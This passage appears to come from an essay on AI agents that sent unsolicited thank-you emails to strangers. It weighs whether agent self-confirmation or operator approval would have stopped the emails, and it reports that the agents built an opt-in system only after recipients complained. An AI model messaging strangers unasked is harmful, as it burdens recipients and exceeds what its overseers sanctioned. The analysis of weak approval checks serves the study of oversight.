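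If a runtime had held every email until the agents confirmed it, the agents would have confirmed them all. An operator who had to approve each message to a stranger might have stopped the emails after the first few, but might also have clicked through hundreds of friendly thank-you notes. After recipients complained, the agents began building a system that would let people opt in to such messages.
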